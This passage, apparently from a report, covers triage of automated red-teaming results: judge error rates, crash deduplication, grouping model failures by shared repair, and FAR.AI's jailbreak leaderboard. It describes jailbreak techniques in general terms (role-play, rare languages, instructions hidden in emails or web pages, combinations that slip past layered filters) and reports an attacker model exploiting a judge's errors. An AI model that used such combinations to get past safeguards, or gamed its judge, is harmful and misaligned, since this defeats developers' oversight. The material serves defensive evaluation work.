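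Judges also do worse on the output of attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 (22 per cent) were. Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, did only slightly better than guessing on average. The test was hard because the first judge had already filtered out the obvious refusals. But the responses that remained are the kind that reach a triage team, so this result is a better guide to the team's workload than agreement on a random sample.

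The worst result comes from a setting with clear written rules. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pose as a customer and catch a flight-booking agent breaking its company's policies. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases under four of these policies and disagreed on one. An automated judge given the same policy text matched them on only 39.6 per cent of the other 207, raising 121 false alarms and missing 4 real violations. Rules that people can apply almost without disagreement may still be too hard for a particular automated judge.

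In one training run, the simulated customer learned to exploit the judge's errors, as OpenAI's attackers had. The judge's reports of the agent changing a booking without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A simple program that checked the agent's recorded actions confirmed none of them, and the agent hardly ever changed a booking at all.

### What each remedy may discard

**Repeated runs.** Moshood and colleagues ran each candidate's prompt through the model four more times, and about 80 per cent of the new answers again counted as compliance. Since only 6 per cent of the candidates were real failures, most of the false reports must have recurred too, which is unsurprising because a model will usually answer a harmless question every time. Running the judge again doesn't help much either, because the judge in *PROBE* gave the same label more than 90 per cent of the time when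 rerun and was still usually wrong.

Repeated runs help rank real failures, but using them to filter reports is risky. A team that discards every reported failure that doesn't recur in four reruns has a 41 per cent chance of discarding a real failure that occurs on one run in five.

A second judge would be checking 312 candidates that had already passed a majority vote of three judges. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were almost unanimous, and consistently wrong, about some kinds of request, so they seem to share blind spots. Judges can also disagree widely. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two newer judges, and the attack success rates they measured on the same models differed by about 30 per cent.

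A team that requires both judges to flag a response will lose every real failure that either one misses. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a judge's labels matched people's on 93 per cent of 200 responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses labelled safe. Requiring that judge's flag would have thrown out 13 of the 112 responses that people considered harmful. It is safer to use disagreement between judges to decide which cases people read first.

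A judge may be wrong because it is given too little evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated support agent. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged, and a judge given only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of them, depending on the type. These flags must have been guesses, because the request and reply were the same as in the fault-free runs, which the judge flagged just as often. When the same model was shown the agent's steps and told to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 fault-free runs. Planted faults are probably easier to spot than natural ones, but showing the judge each step is easy to try.

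For agents, a program can often replace the judge by checking what happened. In *LITMUS* (2026), people reviewed 351 agent cases, and automated checks of the computer's recorded state matched their verdicts slightly more closely than a judge reading the text did. These checks can't detect failures that depend on what a reply means. Mishra and colleagues, who replaced their judge with fixed rules, acknowledge that the rules may miss such violations.

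**Reviewing a sample.** People can label a random sample of responses, measure how often the judge misses failures and raises false alarms, and use those two rates to correct its total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the method:

corrected failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real failures caught − false-alarm rate)

If 1 per cent of responses are harmful, a judge with the *SARSteer* error rates flags 14.5 per cent of all responses, and the formula recovers the 1 per cent. The result is fragile because it depends on the small difference between the flag rate and the false-alarm rate. If the team's sample had put the false-alarm rate at 12.7 instead of 13.7 per cent, the corrected failure rate would be about 2 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that weak judges make these corrections unstable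 and that error rates measured on one model may not hold for another.

A corrected rate also doesn't show which candidates are real failures. If reviewers had read a random 50 of the 312, they would have found about three real failures and missed the other 16. Teams can read the worst-looking cases first, as Canesse and colleagues did. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, works the same way, so reviewers may never see a real failure that its judges score as mild.

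Nobody in the study read the 3,105 answers that the judges had not flagged, so 19 is the minimum number of real failures. Reading a random 300 of them would take another 50 hours at 10 minutes each. If all 300 were harmless, the failure rate among unflagged answers would probably be below 1 per cent, but the judges could still have missed up to about 30 failures.

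## Windows Error Reporting: grouping duplicate reports

After reviewers confirm a failure, someone still has to work out whether it comes from a flaw the team already knows about. One person could do that by hand for the 19 real failures that Moshood and colleagues ended up with. Microsoft faced the same task in the late 1990s, when tens of millions of computers ran Windows and Office and programmers could no longer look at crashes one at a time. It built Windows Error Reporting, a service that collects crash reports over the internet and groups them automatically. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the service's first ten years, during which it grew to cover roughly a billion computers.

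In Windows Error Reporting, an "error" is a single event and a "bug" is its root cause in the code, which correspond to a failure and a flaw. The service groups errors that probably share a bug into a "bucket". Ideally, each bucket would contain all the errors caused by one bug and no others.

### How a crash gets its bucket

Sorting starts on the user's computer and finishes on a Microsoft server.

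1. When a program crashes, the computer writes a label. The label gives the name, version and build time of the program, the same three facts about the module (the component file) where the crash happened, and the position of the crashing instruction inside that module.
2. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label. More than 90 per cent of reports end here, because Microsoft already has enough examples of that crash.
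3. If Microsoft wants more, the computer sends a small extract of its memory. The extract includes the call stack, which lists the functions that were running at the time and shows which function had called which.
4. A program on the server, called !analyze, looks for the function most likely to be at fault. It starts with the function that crashed and works back through the callers, giving each a score from 0 to 5. Basic copying routines score 0, because they crash only when another function hands them bad data. The core of Windows scores 1 and most application code scores 4. The highest score takes the blame, and a tie goes to the function nearest the crash.
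5. The server moves the report to a final bucket, mostly according to that function. If Microsoft has linked the bucket to a fix, the user gets the link.

By 2009, !analyze had about 100,000 lines of code and some 500 grouping rules, and Microsoft was adding roughly one rule a week. Grouping crashes took ten years of rule-writing, even though a crash leaves much better evidence than a bad chatbot answer.

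### Splitting one bug and merging several

A grouping rule can mistakenly split one bug over several buckets or merge several bugs into one. Microsoft wrote rules to reduce both errors, but rules that reduce one tend to increase the other. For example, adding the version number to the label separates bugs that occur in different releases, but it also initially splits a single bug that persists from one release to the next. Windows XP couldn't detect what a frozen program was waiting for, so all freezes of one version of a program went into one bucket, even when different bugs caused them.

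Glerum and colleagues estimated the amount of splitting from an internal Microsoft trial of Office 2010. They counted reports outside the main bucket for their bug and reports that were alone in a bucket.

| Share of reports | PowerPoint | Word | Excel | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the bug's main bucket | 30.6% | 19.3% | 17.2% | 7.7% |
| Alone in a bucket | 6.2% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
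| Total | 36.8% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.7% |

They treat the totals as upper limits, since a few of the lone reports may come from bugs that had occurred only once. But the first row counts only the splits that programmers noticed while working through the buckets, so there may be more among the buckets nobody had opened yet.

Merging seems to have been rarer. Microsoft kept the memory extracts from Windows system crashes for six months and re-sorted them whenever it improved the rules. The new rules never moved more than 3.7 per cent of a month's crashes, although this figure leaves out any merges the new rules could not detect.

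Splitting reports of one bug across several buckets wastes time, because two programmers may investigate the same bug. Merging reports of different bugs into one bucket can hide one bug behind another, but Glerum and colleagues argue that this corrects itself in a system of this size. Once programmers fix the more common bug, reports of the other keep arriving and soon make up most of the bucket. The same argument applies to automated red-teaming only if the developer keeps running the attacker after a repair and doesn't discard new reports because they resemble a closed one.

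### Deciding what to fix by counting

Programmers sorted their buckets by number of reports and started with the biggest. A better method was to add up the reports in all the buckets for each function and start with the function that had the most, because crashes at different points in one function often have the same cause.

This worked because a few bugs caused most of the crashes. In Word, 0.057 per cent of the buckets held the most common quarter of reports, and 91.7 per cent held the rarest quarter. Across the four Office programs, between 7 and 12 per cent of the buckets held three-quarters of the reports. Three weeks into the 9,000-user trial, programmers had fixed the bugs behind more than 22 per cent of reports. In Windows Vista, the 500 largest buckets held 65 per cent of reports. That share fell to 58 per cent after the first service pack, as programmers removed the most common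 bugs. Splitting probably makes these figures a little too extreme, because some of the tiny buckets belong to bugs that already have a large one.

Large numbers of reports also revealed causes that no single crash would have. One group of crashes seemed to come from a part of Windows that records events, but 96 per cent of the affected computers were running the same driver from another company, which then found the bug in its own code.

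Bucket counts were a good guide because the reports came from people using their computers, so a big bucket usually meant many people were having trouble. One exception came in February 2007, when malware called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in a loop. Reports of the crash rose to almost 1.2 million a day, and a single computer sent 27,000 reports.

An automated attacker is more like that one computer. It reports whatever it often tries and succeeds at, so the size of a group mostly reflects the attacker's habits. In software, those habits can be far from what developers care about. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the flight-booking study of the same name, compared the bugs that AI agents reported in 20 open-source projects with the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Most of the reported bugs were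 real, but for every model fewer than 9 per cent matched one that the maintainers fixed. Among bugs of the same type, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. So when ten runs report the same bug, the developer mainly learns that the agent finds it easily.

Ranking failures by count also works less well for language models, because their failures vary more in how much harm they do. Most program crashes do roughly similar harm, so developers can reasonably fix the rare ones last. But they should fix a rare failure that gives useful help with a weapon before a common one that produces rude jokes.

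### 57,044 "unique" crashes from nine bugs

Microsoft could only estimate how well its buckets matched real bugs. Klees and colleagues (2018) measured the match directly in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. Fuzzing searches for crashes automatically by feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs. The researchers fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes compiler-generated names, and collected 57,142 inputs that crashed it.

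Developers had spent years fixing cxxfilt since that version, and the researchers used those fixes to identify the bug behind each crash. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each later change to its source files, and ran every crashing input on every version. If an input stopped causing a crash at a particular version, they attributed it to the bug fixed there, so inputs that stopped at the same fix had the same bug. They also used tools that detect memory errors even when the program doesn't crash, and they read each fix to check that it repaired only one bug. One change combined five repairs, which they counted separately.

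All but about a hundred of the inputs came from nine bugs. The
remaining inputs came from bugs that nobody had fixed or had causes the researchers couldn't explain. The fuzzer counts a crash as unique if it takes a new route through the code. This rule gave 57,044 unique crashes, or more than 6,300 for each of the nine bugs. Stack hashing, a common alternative, compares the last few functions on the call stack. With three functions, it gave 595 groups, or 66 for each bug.

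Stack hashing also merged bugs, and about 16 per cent of the groups contained crashes from more than one cause. Three bugs accounted for 98 per cent of the crashing inputs. A rarer bug had produced only two, both in groups shared with other bugs, so a team that kept one example from each group could easily have discarded both.

Changing the number of functions compared reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose a function damages a piece of text, and the program crashes later when a different function tries to print it. If the rule compares five functions, the crash looks different depending on which part of the program requested the text, so reports of the same bug are split into separate groups. If it compares only two, reports of every bug that damages text before printing end up in the same group.

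The mistakes can also distort a comparison of search tools. In one case, a newer fuzzer found many more "unique" crashes than an older one, far more than chance would explain, but its lead in actual bugs was small enough to be chance. A company could be misled in the same way if it compares two automated attackers by how many different-looking failures each finds.

Language models have since made crash grouping much more accurate. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025), in *GPTrace*, used one to turn each crash record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then grouped the crashes that lay close together. They tested this on more than 300,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs, with one score for each kind of error:

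purity = crashes that belong to the commonest bug in their group ÷ all crashes

inverse purity = crashes that are in the largest group for their bug ÷ all crashes

Purity falls when reports of different bugs are merged into one group, and inverse purity falls when reports of the same bug are split across groups. Stack hashing averaged 98 per cent for purity and 69 per cent for inverse purity, while the new method scored 98 and 94 per cent. On the hardest program, which had eight bugs, stack hashing made 825 groups and the new method made 22.

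A grouping method can score well even when it would lead programmers to miss bugs. With a different language model, the same method put every crash from that program into one group. Inverse purity was 100 per cent, and purity was 79 per cent because one bug had caused most of the crashes. A programmer who picked one crash from the group would probably have found that bug and missed the other seven.

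### Matching reports by their text

Many bug reports are written by people and include no crash record, so the grouping program has only the text to compare. Two people may describe the same bug differently, or use the same phrase, such as "won't start", for different bugs.

The early method reduced each report to its significant words and showed the triager the earlier reports that shared most of them. Runeson, Alexandersson and Nyholm (2007), in *Detection of duplicate defect reports using natural language processing*, tried this at the phone maker Sony Ericsson and concluded that it could find about two-thirds of the duplicates. *A Replicated Study on Duplicate Detection* (2014) repeated the test on public Android reports with an ordinary search engine, which did best when a report's title counted three times as much as its description.

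In *Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) suspected that old data had misled researchers. Much of the field had tested its tools on the same reports from 1998 to 2014. When Zhang's team compared three leading tools on old and recent reports, accuracy differed significantly in five of six comparisons. They then built a new test from six projects' reports for 2018 to 2020. The best tool put the right earlier report among its top five suggestions in 40 to 60 per cent of cases. On most of the projects, that tool was a ten-year-old program that compares words and form fields. It beat its strongest rival, a neural network, by an average of 22 per cent, though the neural network did relatively well on the projects with the most reports to learn from.

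Language models have helped with parts of this task. *CUPID* (2023) used ChatGPT to pick out the keywords in a report and the same ten-year-old program to match reports. The program then had the right report in its top ten 60 to 65 per cent of the time. In *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025), a general-purpose language model made a shortlist of similar crashes and GPT-4o reordered it. This combination did worse than a model trained specifically on crash records. GPT-4o could only reorder the shortlist, so it could not recover a duplicate the first step had missed.

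A stricter approach is to ask the language model whether two reports have the same cause. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) gave ten models 75 reports from a firmware project and told them to call two reports duplicates only if they had the same root cause, not just the same topic. There were only two confirmed pairs of duplicates, and almost every model found one of them. This result may overstate how well the models did, because the researchers confirmed pairs by checking the models' suggestions and so would not have counted a duplicate that every model missed. Showing the models examples of past duplicates mostly led to more false matches.

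Paina and colleagues got the best results by asking whether fixing the cause of either of two bugs would also fix the other. Their judge, also a language model, decides this after reading both bug descriptions and the relevant code. A trial with 307 findings had 17,177 possible pairs. Simple similarity rules cut these to about 460 (2.7 per cent) without losing any of the 67 pairs that experts had matched. In each run, the judge then found 65 or 66 of the 67 and made at most one false match.

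That accuracy may not carry over to model failures. The judge could see which lines of code each bug involved, and someone reading code can often work out what changing a line will do. Nobody can point to the weights that caused a bad answer, so a judge comparing two failing conversations would have to guess how a round of training would affect both.

### Ten conversations and five counts

Call stacks can't separate a language model's failures, because the model runs the same code, layer by layer, for every answer, harmful or harmless. Grouping by call stack would put every failure into one group. Developers have to group failures by something else, and their choice can considerably change how many flaws they count.

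In an invented example, an automated attacker has produced ten confirmed failures by an assistant that can read email and browse the web.

| No. | How the attack worked | Rule broken | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play | Weapons | |
| 2 | Role-play | Weapons | Almost the same as 1 |
| 3 | Role-play | Weapons | |
| 4 | Role-play | Private data | |
| 5 | Request in a rare language | Weapons | |
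| 6 | Request in a rare language | Private data | |
| 7 | Request in a rare language | Private data | Almost the same as 6 |
| 8 | Instruction hidden in an email | Private data | |
| 9 | Instruction hidden in a web page | Private data | |
| 10 | Instruction hidden in a web page | Private data | Almost the same as 9 |

The developers eventually make four repairs. Training on role-play stops conversations 1 to 4, and training in the rare language stops 5 to 7. A change to the email reader stops 8, and a change to the browser stops 9 and 10. The scores below treat failures stopped by the same repair as duplicates, following Klees and colleagues.

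| Grouped by | Groups | Flaws counted | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 1–2, 3, 4, 5, 6–7, 8, 9–10 | 7 | 100% | 70% |
| Internal activity | 1–3, 4, 5, 6–7, 8–10 | 5 | 90% | 80% |
| Shared repair | 1–4, 5–7, 8, 9–10 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Attack technique | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10 | 3 | 90% | 100% |
| Rule broken | 1–3 with 5, 4 with 6–10 | 2 | 50% | 80% |

The scores show typical ways each method can go wrong, but they don't rank the methods in general because they depend on how the example was set up.

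Wording is the easiest thing to compare, and a program can compare it across a million conversations. But grouping failures by wording splits one flaw into several groups whenever the attacker finds a new way to phrase the same trick, which mostly wastes reading time. It can also put different flaws in the same group, because two similar prompts can fail for different reasons.

Grouping reports by attack technique comes closer to grouping them by cause. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a study at Sapienza University of Rome in which 48 students each spent two hours attacking an Italian language model over several messages. The researchers labelled each conversation with the techniques it contained. A long conversation can contain several techniques, and FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that attackers can combine a few techniques into many jailbreaks. The groups then overlap, so adding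 them up no longer gives the number of flaws. In the invented example, grouping by technique also merges the email flaw with the browser flaw, because both attacks hide an instruction in something the assistant reads.

Grouping failures by the rule they broke helps a team decide who should review each one, since a weapons specialist can take one group and a privacy lawyer the other, but it is a poor guide to causes. A team that read just conversations 1 and 4, one from each group, would learn only about role-play.

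A model's internal activity is the closest equivalent to Microsoft's memory extracts. A developer can record a model's internal signals as it processes each prompt and group failures with similar patterns. Those signals also reflect the subject of the conversation, which is why weapons and private data are in separate groups in the example even though one repair fixes both. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's signals. The number of groups also depends on how similar two patterns must be to be grouped together. Herter and colleagues faced the same choice with crashes. Their program tries many settings and, among the groupings that score well, picks the one with the fewest groups, because they reason that a bug missed this time will probably turn up in the next round.

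Any of these methods could be scored against repairs in a real model, as in the table, but scoring requires both a set of groups and a set of repairs. Perez and colleagues had 100 clusters but no repairs to compare them with. Canesse and colleagues had repairs, but some reworded versions of the failing prompts still caused failures. Those prompts might reveal a second flaw, or the repair might have been incomplete.

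### Testing for a shared repair

The rule behind the cxxfilt experiment, which applies to any system, is that two failures come from one flaw if the same minimal repair stops both. *FuzzerAid* (2022), a later study of crash grouping, uses the same rule. The repair must be minimal because a model that refused every request would stop all ten failures in the example, and the developers would wrongly conclude that there had been only one flaw. They therefore have to check that the repaired model still answers harmless requests, including ones that resemble the attacks.

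The test takes more work on a language model. Klees and colleagues needed about 46 million runs, but each run of a small program takes very little time and usually gives a definite result. With a model, ruling out a failure that occurs once in 50 runs takes about 150 clean runs. Testing four trial repairs on ten conversations would therefore take about 6,000 runs, plus the work of making the four repaired versions.

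Some results will still be unclear. If training on role-play cut the failure rate of conversation 4 from 40 to 15 per cent, the developers would have to decide whether the failure counts as stopped. They should choose the threshold before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick the one that closes the most reports.

The number of flaws also depends on which kind of repair the developers try. In the example, they fixed the email reader and the browser separately. They might instead have trained the model to ignore instructions in anything it reads, which could have stopped conversations 8 to 10 with one repair and reduced the count from four flaws to three. Klees and colleagues accept that what counts as a distinct bug is partly subjective, even in ordinary code. This matters little to a team planning its own work, because it needs to know how many repairs to make. But two companies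 that publish flaw counts may be counting different things, and estimates of undiscovered flaws based on those counts have the same problem.

The biggest practical difficulty is that the team has to sort its queue before it has made any repairs. It can start with a rough grouping that is more likely to split one flaw across several groups than to put two flaws in the same group, then correct the grouping as it makes repairs. Grouping the ten conversations by technique, rule broken and where the hostile text entered gives six groups, none of which mixes two flaws. After each repair, the developers re-test every stored failure, including those in other groups, much as Microsoft re-sorted its stored crashes when it improved its rules. Training on role-play to fix conversations 1 to 3 would also fix conversation 4, and training in the rare language to fix conversation 5 would also fix 6 and 7.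 These two repairs would therefore close two other groups that nobody had worked on.

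## FAR.AI's leaderboard: hundreds of jailbreaks from known techniques

In public comparisons between companies, too, it is hard to tell how many flaws the failures come from. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, attacked four leading models with automatic combinations of known techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports as many as 385 jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) for one model and none for two others. The 385 could come from 385 separate flaws or from a few missing defences, and the developer's workload depends on which it is.

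### Building and testing the attacks

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote each one as a general-purpose version because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate. Twenty-three core techniques carry the harmful request and can be used alone as attacks. The others strengthen an attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. A program can combine the 67 techniques in more than 100 million valid ways.

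FAR.AI tested 1,500 of these combinations. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer wrote the other 500. Both sets were spread about evenly over the 23 core techniques. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75 per cent).

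Testing every combination on the full set of requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, which took 60,000 attempts, and dropped it from any domain where fewer than four attempts succeeded. The remaining combinations had to succeed on half of 24 further requests before FAR.AI tested them on the full set. The first screen loses few universal jailbreaks, since one that succeeds three-quarters of the time has a 97 per cent chance of passing.

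An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed. One checked that the answer complied, another that it addressed the request, and the third that it contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judges wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of unsuccessful attempts as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones.

False alarms matter much less here than in the study by Moshood and colleagues, where each flagged answer was a separate report. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent, a jailbreak that never worked would be credited with about two successes out of 72, far short of the 54 needed to reach 75 per cent. Missed successes are the bigger problem. If the judges missed 23.6 per cent of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent. In biology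 the judges missed a third, so at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67 per cent. They probably miss fewer of the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces, and ten jailbreaks did reach 75 per cent in biology on an older model. Even so, the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

### The counts

| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert-guided search (500 tried) |
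|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Each count includes only jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. The expert's set was half the size of the random set, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. The expert's success rate was about 12 times that of random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two searches also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

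FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. A company that tracked only the random-search total would conclude that its safeguards had got worse and miss the improvement in biology.

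### The cost of finding one

FAR.AI's main measure of robustness is the cost of finding a jailbreak. The simple version is an average:

cost per jailbreak = amount spent testing a model ÷ universal jailbreaks found

Random search cost about $58 per jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. Unlike the number of jailbreaks, the cost per jailbreak doesn't rise just because the tester tries more combinations. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random combinations on Grok 4.5, it would probably have found about 126 jailbreaks for twice the money, still at about $58 each.

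FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyberattacks alone. It also mistakenly describes the $58 average as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The average covers jailbreaks that are universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second version:

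expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works × allowance for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and continues to 103 only if at least half of the first eight succeed. The allowance raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea, since an attacker who hasn't thought of that idea will find none of them. Excluding biology, the second version estimates the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain.

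The two versions differ on where Grok 4.5 is weakest. By the simple average, its cyberattack jailbreaks cost the least. In the second version, they cost the most of the four domains with jailbreaks, and chemical weapons jailbreaks cost the least. This may be because the cyberattack jailbreaks resembled each other more or worked less reliably. The order of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of the second version, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

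### What a count of zero shows

Neither formula gives a cost when nobody finds a jailbreak, but a run of failures still limits how common jailbreaks can be. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 random combinations and none works. If 3 in 1,000 of all combinations worked, the chance of seeing no success would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

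highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of failed attempts

At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker would try 333 combinations on average before one worked. If each cost $10 to test, the expected cost would be at least $3,330. With only 100 failed attempts, the bound would be $333, so it depends on how many combinations the tester tried.

FAR.AI's version of this calculation gives more than $14,200. The figure is the same wherever it found no universal jailbreak, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it can't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount, but it is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. In the invented example, an attacker has a 26 per cent chance of success within the first 100 combinations, for $1,000 or less.

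The bound also applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run, although they can work well on the most robust models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that a universal jailbreak discovered elsewhere did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

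Other testers use different measures. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured how long it took to find a jailbreak. The institute's testers broke every model, but for some models the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, this was 5.7 per cent for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

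### 385 flaws or a few missing defences

The figure of 385 is a poor measure of how many repairs are needed, because it depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If the 6.3 per cent success rate for randomly chosen combinations held across all 100 million valid ones, they would include more than 6 million universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's allowance for near-duplicates gives a much smaller number. It measures the overlap between two jailbreaks as the techniques they share divided by all the techniques in either. If one combines techniques A, B and C and the other A, B and D, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. For equally effective jailbreaks that all overlap to the same degree, the formula reduces to:

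effective number = jailbreaks ÷ (1 + (jailbreaks − 1) × overlap)

The 385 jailbreaks count as two if their overlap is 0.5, and as about ten if it is 0.1. Both overlap values are invented, and the formula compares only the techniques used, so it can't show whether one fix would stop two jailbreaks that share none.

The 385 successes must involve at least 18 of the 23 core techniques, because the expert wrote about 22 combinations for each. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 involve at least 11. A developer who tried to block the core techniques one at a time would have many to work through. A model that fails against most of them probably lacks some more general protection.

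FAR.AI takes this view. It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack and that other companies already run defences against each class. It recommends four:

- monitoring the model's private reasoning
- monitoring the model's internal signals
- filtering inputs and outputs independently of the model
- training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's

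Grok 4.5 would have at most four large items in its repair queue if its jailbreaks were grouped by missing defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's less optimistic position that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

Some of the best evidence for FAR.AI's view comes from a control test. The researchers repeatedly sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the company's systems blocked before the model could answer. The table shows the average results for the two types of request and the cost from the second formula.

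| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 | 90% |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

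SpaceXAI and Google blocked most plain requests only in biology, which is also the only domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for their models. The lack of such a filter could therefore explain many of the jailbreaks in other domains, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's systems blocked few plain requests about chemical weapons or explosives, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in either domain, so some other defence must have stopped them. And Grok 4.5's chemical requests were partly filtered, yet that was still its cheapest domain to break by this formula.

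In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave explained why companies built safeguards against biological misuse first. Their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and new safeguards take about a year to prepare for production. Harmless and dangerous requests are also easier to tell apart in biology than in cybersecurity. Code for a malicious program can closely resemble code for an operating-system driver, so a broad filter on cyberattacks would block many paying programmers.

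Broad filters inconvenience people even in biology. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. The leaderboard doesn't measure how filters affect harmless requests, because FAR.AI's 360 requests are all harmful.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned its argument into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The first version requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that nobody can reliably get usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks by using a known or easily discovered combination of these techniques. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide, though one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

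A shared minimum is useful because developers disagree about what is urgent. Gleave recalls one company giving top priority to a kind of jailbreak that another said was not on its roadmap. The Standard lets developers choose their repairs but requires them to stop every reliable jailbreak of this kind. If SpaceXAI stopped 384 of the 385 jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 would still fail. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show partial progress such as the improvement in biology, so developers also need the results for each domain.

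### How combinations survive when each part is blocked

Counting by class can also make a model look safer than it is. According to Gleave, almost none of the techniques work alone, but they succeed when an attacker combines them. A hypothetical model has an input filter, training to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter. One technique hides the request from the input filter, another persuades the model to answer, and a third disguises the answer from the output filter. Each technique fails alone because the other two layers stop the attack. A tester who tried them separately would mark all three classes as blocked, even though the combination would get through.

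The developer can't assign this failure to a single class. Strengthening any of the three layers would stop this combination, but the attacker might switch to a technique that gets past the stronger layer. Testing every class separately takes 67 tests, but the same techniques form up to 2,211 pairs and far more combinations of three or more. FAR.AI therefore recommends that developers test combinations and turn each jailbreak they find into a reusable template.

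Gleave warns that monitors that read a model's internal signals can all fail together, so two of them may provide little more protection than one. Gleave's first choice is to monitor the model's reasoning, because even a jailbroken model usually describes the harmful task there. This could catch many jailbreaks regardless of which techniques they combine.

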